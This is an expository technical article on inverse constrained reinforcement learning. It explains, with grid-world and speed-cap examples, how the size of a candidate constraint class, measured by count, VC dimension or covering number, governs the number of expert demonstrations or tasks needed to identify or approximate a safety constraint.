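# How the size of a set of candidate constraints affects the data needed to identify the right one

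## What does it mean to identify a constraint, and how is a set of candidates measured?

Constraint inference means working out which behaviour is off limits by watching someone who already stays within the limits. The constraint may be a set of forbidden states and actions, or a cost whose expected total must stay under a threshold. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whatever its kitchen task, which is a rule human helpers follow without having it written down. Drivers likewise keep to speeds and gaps that depend on the traffic and the weather, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built some of the test environments in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from recorded highway traffic.

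A learner starts with a set of possible constraints, called the candidate class, and uses data to rule out members. A larger class is more likely to contain the true constraint but generally takes more data to narrow. How much more depends on the learner's goal and on how one measures the class and the data.

### Decision processes with a constraint

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions, possibly at random. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

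A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $b$. The agent now solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

When $b$ is above zero, the constraint is soft, meaning the agent may incur high costs on some trajectories if it offsets them with low costs on others, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If costs are never negative and $b$ is zero, the agent cannot take any step with a non-zero cost. The cost function then reduces to a list of forbidden state-action pairs, because the size of a non-zero cost no longer matters. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on this reduction throughout.

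A policy can be described by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The constraint then becomes $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)b$, which is linear in $\rho_\pi$. So a cost function defines a flat boundary in the space of occupancy measures, with the permitted policies on one side.

### The inverse problem

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) reverses this problem. The learner has the reward, the process without its cost, and demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert who pursues the reward and obeys the true constraint. It looks for a constraint that explains the expert's behaviour.

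The evidence for a constraint is reward that the expert passed up. If a shortcut would have given more reward and the expert avoided it, something about the shortcut was probably forbidden. This inference requires knowing the reward, because otherwise the expert might simply dislike the shortcut. Different pairings of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so most ICRL work takes the reward as given.

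Even with a known reward, the learner needs some restriction on what it will consider. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what goes wrong without one. They model an expert who favours high-reward trajectories without always taking the best. If $C$ is the forbidden set, a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability $e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C)$, where $Z(C)$ sums $e^{R}$ over every trajectory that $C$ permits. For $N$ independent demonstrations, none of which violates $C$, the likelihood is

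$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)^N}.$$

The numerator is the same for every such $C$, so the likeliest constraint is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. Forbidding another state-action pair can only remove terms from that sum. If every subset of pairs is a candidate, the maximum-likelihood constraint therefore forbids every pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. For example, a kitchen robot that learned this way from demonstrations of making toast would infer that opening the oven is forbidden.

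Restricting the candidate class may exclude the true constraint. A problem is realisable when the class contains the true constraint. Kim and colleagues assume this, and so do Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, where an agent asks a person which actions are safe. The agent follows a policy only if it is safe under every candidate that fits the answers so far, or if it is a fallback policy known to be safe from the start. This rule guarantees safety throughout training, but only if the class contains the true constraint.

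### A grid with 81 cells

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a 9-by-9 grid, which is small enough to count by hand. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and must reach the bottom-right one. It moves one cell at a time, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and its reward is minus the distance travelled. Their version included forbidden actions and kinds of ground as well as forbidden cells. Here we consider only forbidden cells and compare three candidate classes.

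| Candidate class | Number of candidates | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one forbidden cell | 81 | 4.4 |
| At most three forbidden cells | 88,642 | 11.4 |
| Any set of forbidden cells | $2^{81}$, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 56.1 |

The middle figure is $1 + 81 + 3{,}240 + 85{,}320$, the number of ways to forbid zero, one, two or three cells. All three counts include constraints that forbid the start or the goal, although any successful demonstration rules these constraints out.

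Suppose an expert always follows a shortest permitted path, and a single forbidden cell in the middle of the bottom row blocks the straight path of length 8. Several detours tie for shortest, each with two diagonal steps and a length of $6 + 2\sqrt{2}$, about 8.83. If the expert moves up to the second row at once and comes down only at the goal, it skips seven cells of the bottom row, and a learner with the 81-member class can conclude only that one of those seven is forbidden. If the expert skips only the middle cell, a single demonstration is enough to identify it as the forbidden one.

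If the forbidden cell is instead in the middle of the top row, the expert walks straight along the bottom row every time. One such walk shows that nine cells are allowed, which leaves 72 of the 81 candidates. It leaves 62,269 candidates in the class of at most three forbidden cells, and $2^{72}$ in the class of all sets. Further walks by this expert on this task remove no more candidates. A constraint is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, so this constraint is not identifiable from these walks.

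### Three goals

What the learner has achieved after that straight walk depends on what it was after.

If the goal is exact recovery, the learner has failed, because it can't distinguish the forbidden cell from 71 others. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems" because the conditions that make it attainable are so strong. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still describes ICRL methods as having few theoretical guarantees of accurate recovery. There is also some doubt about what a learner would recover. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) points out that a careful expert avoids both the states that count as failures and every state from which failure has become unavoidable. For a car near a wall, that includes being a few metres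 away at high speed. Demonstrations reveal this larger set, which depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so it may not carry over to a different car.

A learner can aim instead for all the constraints that explain the expert. On the grid that means reporting the 72 survivors, and the walk along the bottom row has already delivered them. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) take this approach in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal once that cost is in force, and they keep only the feasible costs that forbid as little as possible. Their conditions sort state-action pairs by what the expert did:

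- An action the expert takes has the same expected future cost as the expert's policy.
- An action the expert avoids, though it would have raised the reward, has a strictly higher expected cost.
- An action the expert avoids, and which would have gained nothing, has no higher expected cost than the expert's policy.

A learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every truly feasible cost has an estimated cost within $\varepsilon$ of it, and every estimated cost has a truly feasible one within $\varepsilon$. Distance is measured by the expected costs the two functions assign to optimal policies. Requiring both conditions stops a learner from succeeding by returning an enormous set. A learner that keeps only minimal explanations can miss forbidden cells that have no effect on what the expert does. For this reason, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one in two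 of the four grid worlds on which Yue and colleagues tested their algorithms. On the 9-by-9 grid, if the class includes the possibility that no cell is forbidden, that is the minimal explanation of a straight walk.

Finally, the learner may only want a policy as safe and as rewarding as the expert's. For the same start and goal, any of the 72 surviving candidates will do, because the best path under each is the same straight line. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the candidate under which the learner's policy compares worst with the expert's and improves the policy against it. Once the learner incurs no more cost than the expert under the worst candidate, it also incurs no more under the true one, because the true one is in the class, so the learner doesn't need to identify it.

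Their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot show that an algorithm can learn a good policy without recovering the exact constraint. The true constraint was either a cap on speed or a line that the robot must not cross, and the algorithm recovered it in both cases when the experts were near-optimal. With random noise added to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the resulting policy earned a higher reward than the expert and was just as safe.

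Most experimental work uses this standard. Liu, Luo and colleagues score a learned constraint by how often the resulting policy violates the true constraint, and by how much reward the policy collects before any violation. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do without a learned constraint. Their algorithm estimates how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones, and uses that estimate in the values it assigns to actions.

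Matching the expert is the least demanding of these goals, but it also transfers least well to new tasks. If the grid agent must instead cross from the top-left cell to the top-right one, the difference between the 72 remaining candidates begins to matter, because an agent that settled on the wrong one may walk through the forbidden cell.

### Measuring a class

The obvious measure of a finite class is its cardinality, the number of candidates. The logarithm of that number is more useful, because the number of demonstrations needed to choose from the class grows with it. Going from 81 candidates to 88,642 multiplies the count by more than a thousand but the logarithm by only 2.6.

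Many natural classes are infinite. "Never exceed speed $v$" is a different constraint for every value of $v$. One can instead measure a class by counting its free parameters. A speed cap has one, and a rectangular no-go area on a floor, with sides parallel to the walls, has four. In one of the two settings that Zhang and colleagues study, the form of the constraint is known, so learning it means finding the values of a few parameters. In the other, the constraint is a neural network, and the parameters are its weights.

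The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of a set's size, though. The rule "forbid position $x$ whenever $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive" has a single parameter $\theta$, but it can fit any pattern of allowed and forbidden labels on any number of suitably placed points if $\theta$ can be made large enough.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures that flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A speed cap has VC dimension 1 because it can allow or forbid any single speed, but it cannot forbid 30 km/h while allowing 50. The rectangle has VC dimension 4. For any subset of four points arranged in a diamond, some rectangle encloses exactly that subset. This is impossible with five points, because a rectangle that encloses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also encloses any that remain. The sine rule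 has infinite VC dimension.

On the grid, the class with exactly one forbidden cell has VC dimension 1, because none of its candidates forbids two cells together. The class with at most three forbidden cells has VC dimension 3, and the class of all sets has VC dimension 81. The VC dimension of a finite class is never above the base-2 logarithm of its size, because labelling $d$ points in every way takes at least $2^d$ different candidates. It can be far below that limit. The logarithms for the three grid classes are 6.3, 16.4 and 81, so the two measures agree only for the class of all sets.

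VC dimension applies to yes/no rules. For costs that take a range of values, the corresponding measure is the covering number, the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to lie within a chosen distance of at least one of them. If the cost of entering a cell is between 0 and 1, five values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are enough to get within 0.1 of any possible cost. If each of the 81 cells has its own cost, the covering number is $5^{81}$, with natural logarithm 130.4. Reducing the distance to 0.05 raises it to $10^{81}$, with logarithm 186.5. An infinite class thus behaves like a finite list whose length depends on the chosen distance.

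### What counts as a sample

Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, and researchers count that data in at least four units.

Scobee and Sastry count trajectories, and their main grid result uses 100. Some trajectories are more informative than others, as the two detours round the middle cell showed, so the number needed also depends on who chooses the start and the goal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose them, because passive methods may need a large number of demonstrations.

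For new tasks, Kim and colleagues count each task as one sample, consisting of a reward function and the expert's behaviour under it. Their analysis ignores the error that comes from seeing only finitely many trajectories per task. Yue and colleagues count environment samples. In each one, the learner tries an action and observes the next state. The learner also sees what the expert would do in the states it visits. Bennett and colleagues separately count episodes of acting in the environment and a person's answers about whether a particular action in a particular state is safe. The person answers only about states the agent has already encountered.

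Results in different units are not directly comparable. One walk along the bottom row of the grid is a single trajectory, but it contains eight state-action pairs. A learner that tried the same moves itself would use eight environment samples, and a person who judged each move would give eight answers. A hundred such walks with the same start and goal are still one task.

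## How many demonstrations does it take to choose from a finite list of candidates?

In the simplest case, a learner must identify the true constraint from a finite list that includes it, using independent demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. It also depends on how easily a demonstration distinguishes the true constraint from each false one, which often matters more than the length of the list.

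### Ruling candidates out

An expert who obeys the constraint never enters a forbidden cell, so each visited cell eliminates every candidate that forbids it. If the expert also takes the best permitted path for the task, any better path must contain a forbidden cell, which eliminates every candidate that permits the whole path. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) combines both kinds of evidence. Its algorithm samples paths that are better than the demonstrated ones, then solves an integer program with one variable per cell, equal to 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if not. The variables along a demonstration must add up to zero, and those along each better path must add up to at least one.

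The paths the expert didn't take can also rule out many candidates. On the 9-by-9 grid, suppose the middle cell of the bottom row is forbidden and the expert's detour skips only that cell. The nine cells it visits must be allowed, which reduces the 88,642 candidates with at most three forbidden cells to 62,269. But the straight path was shorter, and the expert visited every other cell on it, so the middle cell must be forbidden. At most two of the other 71 unvisited cells can then be forbidden, which leaves only 2,557 candidates.

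The general argument needs one number. The separation of a false candidate is the probability that one demonstration gives evidence against it, and here that evidence is an outright contradiction. Suppose the separation is at least $p$ for every false candidate in the class $F$. A given false candidate then survives $N$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. The chance that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their individual chances, a step known as the union bound:

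$$\Pr(\text{some false candidate survives}) \le |F|\,e^{-pN}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 74 demonstrations for the class with exactly one forbidden cell, 144 for at most three, and 592 for any number. The largest class has more than $10^{22}$ times as many members as the smallest but requires only eight times as many demonstrations, if $p$ is the same for both.

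Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive the same formula for learning from labelled examples. They don't assume that every false candidate is well separated from the true one, so their conclusion is weaker. After that many examples, every remaining candidate errs on less than a fraction $p$ of new ones. A false candidate can remain only if it is hard to distinguish from the true one.

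### Weighing likelihoods

Elimination works less well when the expert only tends to choose good paths, as in Scobee and Sastry's model, because the expert may pass up a shortcut even if nothing on it is forbidden. No demonstration can therefore contradict the candidate "nothing is forbidden". The learner has to notice that some attractive behaviour is repeatedly missing from the demonstrations.

Let $m$ be the probability that an expert under no constraint would do something that candidate $C$ forbids. Imposing $C$ removes a share $m$ of the sum $Z$ that normalises the probabilities, so $Z(C) = (1-m)\,Z(\varnothing)$. Every permitted trajectory becomes more probable by a factor of $1/(1-m)$. After $N$ demonstrations that all comply with $C$, the likelihood ratio between $C$ and no constraint is

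$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N}.$$

If $m$ is 0.01, each demonstration raises the odds by about 1 per cent. Starting from even odds, the learner needs $\ln 20 / 0.01005$, or about 300 demonstrations, to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the learner instead gives half of its initial belief to "no constraint" and spreads the other half evenly over 81 candidates, each candidate starts out 1/81 as probable as "no constraint". Making up that difference takes $\ln 81/0.01005$, or about 440 more demonstrations. The total is close to $(\ln 81 + \ln 20)/m$, which is the elimination formula with $m$ in place of $p$ and $\delta = 1/20$.

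Likelihood alone also favours candidates that forbid too much, as shown earlier, until a demonstration contradicts them. Suppose a candidate forbids everything the true constraint does, plus some behaviour that the expert shows with probability $q$ in any one demonstration. It remains consistent with all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^N$. So the learner needs enough demonstrations to see the permitted behaviour, and enough that the absence of forbidden behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance.

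Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each forbidding whichever state, action or feature would remove the most probability from the current model without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities of trajectories under two distributions. Adding a constraint that removes a share $m$ of the model's probability reduces the divergence by exactly $-\ln(1-m)$. The threshold for their main grid result was 0.1, so the algorithm could not add any constraint with $m$ below about 0.095, however many demonstrations it had.

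One of the true constraints in that grid was a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm didn't find it, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to the recorded paths of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but similarly left out some of its squares, because the squares it had already forbidden made the others unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three squares that were free.

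A lower threshold would detect constraints with smaller $m$, but it would also let in more false ones. In the grid experiments, a larger share of the inferred constraints were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model could fit the demonstrations closely and still contain many false constraints.

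### Comparing average costs across tasks

Both arguments so far fail if the expert violates the true constraint even once, because that violation eliminates it from the list. They also don't apply to soft constraints, where only the average cost matters. Kim and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing expected costs, and they measure the amount of data in tasks instead of trajectories.

In their setting, chance draws $K$ tasks independently from some distribution. Each task has its own known reward, but all of them share the same environment and the same unknown constraint. Every task lasts $T$ steps. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate cost $c$, let $J(\pi,c)$ be the expected total cost. Let $\pi_E^\tau$ be the expert's policy on task $\tau$, and $\pi_c^\tau$ the policy that earns the most reward while obeying $c$. The quantity to estimate is the average gap between the two,

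$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi_c^\tau, c) - J(\pi_E^\tau, c)\big].$$

The learner sees only $K$ tasks, so it averages the gap over those. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. If $K$ independent quantities all lie in a range of width $w$, their average differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2/w^2}$. For costs between 0 and 1, the gap on any task lies between $-T$ and $T$, so $w = 2T$. The union bound then covers all the candidates at once, and the chance that any of the $|F|$ estimates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

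$$2|F|\exp\!\left(\frac{-2K\varepsilon^2}{(2T)^2}\right).$$

This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$K \ge \frac{2T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|F|}{\delta}.$$

Kim and colleagues state the result as Lemma 3.3, with $K$ of order $T^2\ln(|F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. They allow costs from $-1$ to 1, which affects only the constant.

Suppose every estimate for the three grid classes must be within $T/10$ with 95 per cent confidence. The table compares the number of tasks with the number of demonstrations given by the elimination formula.

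| Candidate class | Demonstrations, by elimination with $p = 0.1$ | Tasks, by Lemma 3.3 with $\varepsilon = T/10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one forbidden cell | 74 | about 1,600 |
| At most three forbidden cells | 144 | about 3,000 |
| Any set of forbidden cells | 592 | about 12,000 |

The two columns count different things, but much of the gap comes from the difference between $1/p$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. Waiting for an event with probability 0.1 takes around ten attempts, while estimating an average to within a tenth of its scale takes hundreds of observations.

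Theorem 3.5 covers the step from accurate estimates to a constraint that the learner can use on tasks it hasn't seen. It assumes that the experts' average cost under the true constraint is no more than zero, and that every candidate allows at least one policy with a cost of zero or less. The algorithm first discards every candidate that any of the $K$ experts violates. It then searches the rest as described earlier, alternating between choosing a candidate and training policies that obey it.

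Write $\alpha$ for the error per step, so that $\varepsilon = \alpha T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the constraints that the algorithm goes through will produce policies that, on average over new tasks,

- incur at most $\bar\epsilon\,T + 3\alpha T$ more true cost than the expert,
- earn at most $2\alpha T$ less reward than the expert.

The term $\bar\epsilon$ measures how much worse the algorithm's successive choices of candidate were than the best single choice in hindsight. It shrinks with more computation and doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

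The reward guarantee comes from a version of the elimination argument. If none of the $K$ experts violates a candidate, then given enough demonstrated tasks, experts will probably obey it on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new tasks. On those tasks, the learner chooses the best policy from a set that includes the expert's, so it earns at least as much as the expert. On the rest, it can earn up to $2T$ less, because rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. The safety guarantee allows for an estimation error of $\alpha T$, plus up to $2\alpha T$ from tasks where the expert would violate the learned constraint.

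These guarantees are loose at the accuracy used in the table. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and tasks of 100 steps, the theorem allows an average true cost 30 units above the expert's. Reducing that gap to 3 units takes 100 times as many tasks, about 160,000 for the smallest class. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case. In Kim and colleagues' maze experiment, ten tasks were enough to recover the walls approximately.

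The lemma also assumes that each expert's expected cost is known exactly, and estimating it from trajectories could add to the data needed. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the learner would need about 770 trajectories per task, or roughly 1.25 million in total, to estimate the costs of all 81 candidates to within $T/10$ on each of 1,617 tasks with 95 per cent confidence. The estimates could be far noisier if the learner only uses the average over tasks, because errors on different tasks tend to cancel. Discarding every candidate that an individual expert violates is more sensitive to errors, since one bad estimate can remove the true constraint.

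*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) handles both sources of error in a related problem, certifying a policy. It combines a confidence bound for each task, based on finitely many runs, with a bound for generalising from finitely many tasks to new ones.

Even if the cost estimates were perfect, Theorem 3.5 would not guarantee that the learner recovers the true constraint. Suppose a forbidden cell lies on the best path in only one task in a thousand. A learner that never discovers it adds at most $T/1000$ to its average cost, which is well within the guarantee.

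### The fewest demonstrations that could suffice

The results so far show that certain numbers of demonstrations are enough. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the number that any method needs. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains how to use it.

Suppose chance picks the true constraint from $M$ equally likely candidates and the learner guesses which one it is. Its probability of error is at least

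$$1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln M},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the true constraint and the data, meaning the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the constraint. At the start that uncertainty is $\ln M$. To guess reliably, the learner must get almost that much information from the demonstrations.

For $N$ independent demonstrations, $I$ is at most $N$ times the information in one. To bound the information in one demonstration, compare each candidate's distribution over trajectories with any fixed reference distribution. The information cannot exceed the largest KL divergence between a candidate's distribution and the reference. A convenient reference is the behaviour of an expert under no constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's model, candidate $C$ makes each permitted trajectory more probable by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, so the divergence is exactly $-\ln(1-m)$. If no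 candidate forbids more than a share $m$ of unconstrained behaviour, a learner with an error probability of at most $\delta$ needs

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\ln M - \ln 2}{-\ln(1-m)}.$$

If 81 candidates each forbid a different 1 per cent of unconstrained behaviour, no method can identify the true one with 95 per cent reliability from fewer than about 350 demonstrations. Elimination needs about 730, because an expert who obeys one candidate violates any given other one with probability 1/99 in each demonstration. Elimination therefore needs at most about twice as many demonstrations as the best possible method. Both numbers are large because each demonstration carries at most 0.01 nats of information, whereas the answer to a yes/no question can carry up to 0.69.

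*Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning* (2014) gives a version of Fano's inequality based on the average KL divergence between pairs of candidates. This version gives no useful bound for forbidden sets, because the divergence between two candidates is infinite if one permits a trajectory that the other forbids. Comparing every candidate with a common reference, the unconstrained expert, avoids this problem.

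### Near-duplicates

The size of the class appears only inside a logarithm in both the upper and the lower bounds, so the number of demonstrations needed grows slowly with class size as long as the separation $p$ stays the same. But a larger class usually contains candidates that are closer to the truth, and these have the lowest separation.

A list of candidate speed caps shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true cap is 100 km/h, the highest on the list, and traffic varies so that the top speed in each demonstration is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. On average, one demonstration in ten rules out a cap of 90, but only one in a hundred rules out a cap of 99.

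| Spacing of the caps | Candidates | Lowest separation | Elimination formula | Actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 10 | 0.1 | 53 | 29 |
| 1 km/h | 100 | 0.01 | 761 | 299 |
| 0.1 km/h | 1,000 | 0.001 | 9,904 | 2,995 |

All figures are for 95 per cent confidence. Making the list ten times longer raises the number of demonstrations needed about tenfold. The logarithm does not affect the last column, because any demonstration that contradicts the highest false cap also contradicts all the lower ones.

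The extra demonstrations only improve precision. If an error of up to 10 km/h is acceptable, 29 demonstrations are enough for any of the three lists. Scarlett and Cevher's version of Fano's inequality for approximate recovery reflects this by replacing the number of candidates $M$ with $M$ divided by the largest number of candidates for which any one guess would count as correct. Filling in a list with near-duplicates increases both numbers, so their ratio barely changes.

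Near-duplicates can also dominate when the class is far more varied. In the earlier grid, with a forbidden cell in the middle of the top row, suppose each demonstration now crosses from left to right along a row picked at random. The expert takes a shortest permitted path and breaks ties at random. In the class with exactly one forbidden cell, 72 of the 80 false candidates lie outside the top row. A walk along such a candidate's own row contradicts it, and so does any detour in the top row, so its separation is 2/9. A cell right next to the forbidden one is harder to rule out. A demonstration does so only if the top row is picked, which happens one time in nine, and the expert steps on that cell, which happens in a quarter of the detours. Its separation is therefore 1/36.

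With $p = 1/36$, the elimination formula gives 267 demonstrations. Adding up the candidates' individual chances of survival shows that 132 are enough, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the two cells on either side of the forbidden one. The figure would still be 132 if the list contained only the nine cells of the top row.

Allowing every set of forbidden cells wouldn't change the number of demonstrations needed either, although the formula would then give about 2,130. The learner can forbid each cell that no demonstration enters, which means judging 81 cells one at a time instead of comparing $2^{81}$ sets. The same rule banned opening the oven when the demonstrations covered only toast, but it works here because the tasks cover the whole grid and 132 demonstrations are enough to visit all 80 permitted cells with 95 per cent confidence.

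*Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more general form of this cell-by-cell approach. The problem has $n$ yes/no variables and an unknown set of rules, each of which forbids one combination of values for $k$ particular variables. The learner sees random assignments that obey every rule. Leslie Valiant's 1984 algorithm starts with all possible rules and deletes each one that any of these assignments breaks.

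Suppose a random example breaks any given false rule with probability at least $\theta$, leaving aside rules that follow from the true ones and so make no difference. By the same union bound as before, Valiant's algorithm recovers the permitted assignments exactly from

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\Big(k\ln(2n) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples. The logarithm is that of the number of possible rules, which is at most $(2n)^k$, and not of the much larger number of sets of rules. Feng and colleagues prove that if the rules share few variables with one another, and no variable appears in too many of them, $\theta$ stays above a constant as $n$ grows. The number of examples then grows only with $\ln n$. They also use Fano's inequality to show that no method can do fundamentally better, even if no two rules share a variable.

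If rules may share all but one of their variables, identifying the right set can instead take exponentially many examples. Feng and colleagues construct two sets of rules that differ by a single rule, which a random example breaks with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$, so distinguishing them takes exponentially many examples. The size of the class does not predict this difficulty, since the logarithm of the number of possible rule sets of this kind grows no faster than $n\ln n$. For approximate learning to any fixed accuracy, a number of examples proportional to $n^k$ is enough, because a rule that examples would almost never break has almost no effect on which assignments are likely.

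## What replaces the count when the candidates are infinitely many?

If every real number is a possible speed cap, $\ln|F|$ is infinite and the elimination formula gives no answer. But the learner can still find the cap to within 10 km/h from 29 demonstrations, as with the finite lists. Most of the extra candidates make no difference to any data the learner is likely to see, so a better measure counts only the differences that appear in that data.

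### Counting labellings instead of candidates

Labelled data consist of $m$ independent examples of behaviour, each marked as allowed or forbidden. There are infinitely many possible speed caps, but they can label $m$ different speeds in only $m+1$ ways. More generally, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension $d$ can label $m \ge d$ examples in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways. With $d = 3$ and $m = 100$, this bound is about 744,000, out of roughly $10^{30}$ conceivable labellings.

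A union bound over these labellings doesn't quite work, because two candidates can agree on the whole sample and differ elsewhere. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, describe the standard way round this. Imagine a second sample of the same size. A candidate that fits the first sample, but errs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all behaviour, will probably make at least $\varepsilon m/2$ errors on the second. Now shuffle the two samples together and split them again at random. The chance that all those errors land in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. Only the labellings of the $2m$ pooled examples matter, so for $m \ge 8/\varepsilon$,

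$$\Pr(\text{some candidate with error above } \varepsilon \text{ fits the data}) \le 2\left(\frac{2em}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

Setting this to $\delta$ gives a sample size of order

$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The VC dimension is now where $\ln|F|$ was, and the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ is where the separation $p$ was.

The bound's constants are large, so it overestimates the number of examples needed. For speed caps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives about 320 examples however finely spaced the caps are, although 29 are enough. For the grid class with at most three forbidden cells, it gives about 730, against 144 from counting the candidates. Leboeuf and colleagues tightened the bound for this reason. They also calculated that one later bound, which removes a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's original, improves on the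 original only beyond about $10^{335}d$ examples.

### Costs that take a range of values

For costs, the covering number replaces the count. The usual argument, given in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018), is to choose finitely many functions so that every candidate is close to one of them, apply the finite bound to those functions, and allow for the small error from replacing a candidate with its neighbour. Kim and colleagues prove their lemma about comparing costs across tasks only for finite classes, but say that the extension to infinite classes is easy.

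Suppose two costs differ by at most $\eta$ on any step. Over a task of $T$ steps, switching from one to the other changes the expert's expected cost by at most $\eta T$. The same bound holds for the learner's expected cost, even if its policy changes completely, as long as the learner can mix policies and breaks ties in favour of low cost. Its best permitted policy is either the best policy with no constraint or one that uses up the whole threshold $b$, because otherwise mixing in a little of the unconstrained policy would earn more reward without breaking the constraint. The learner's expected cost is therefore the smaller of $b$ and the unconstrained policy's expected cost.

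The average gap $V(c)$ between learner and expert therefore moves by at most $2\eta T$. With $\eta = \varepsilon/(8T)$, moving to the neighbour and back uses half the permitted error, and estimation can use the other half. Writing $\mathcal N(\eta)$ for the covering number, the number of tasks is

$$K \ge \frac{8T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal N(\eta)}{\delta}.$$

Suppose each cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, where the weight vector and the feature vector each have length at most 1. Then $\mathcal N(\eta)$ is at most $(1+2/\eta)^d$. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) uses a bound of the same form for learning rewards. To estimate every gap to within $T/10$ with 95 per cent confidence, a learner needs about 11,000 tasks for two features and 44,000 for ten, so each extra feature adds about 4,000. If each of the grid's 81 cells has its own cost between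 0 and 1, the learner needs about 242,000 tasks.

### Examples of permitted behaviour only

The labelled-data bound limits errors on behaviour like that in the sample. But an expert who obeys the constraint never supplies a forbidden example, so the candidate "nothing is forbidden" makes no errors on the expert's behaviour, however many demonstrations are collected. It may make many errors when an agent with different goals relies on it.

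In what learning theorists call learning from positive examples, the learner sees only permitted cases, but permitting something forbidden still counts as an error. Valiant defended the idea in 1984 by observing that it makes sense to discuss how features are distributed among elephants, but perhaps not among non-elephants.

One cautious rule is to allow only what every surviving candidate allows. Each candidate has a safe set, which contains everything it doesn't forbid. The learner takes the intersection of all the safe sets that contain the demonstrations. This intersection is the smallest set consistent with the data and is called the closure of the demonstrations. If the true constraint is in the class, the closure lies inside the true safe set, so the learner never permits anything forbidden, though it may forbid things that are safe.

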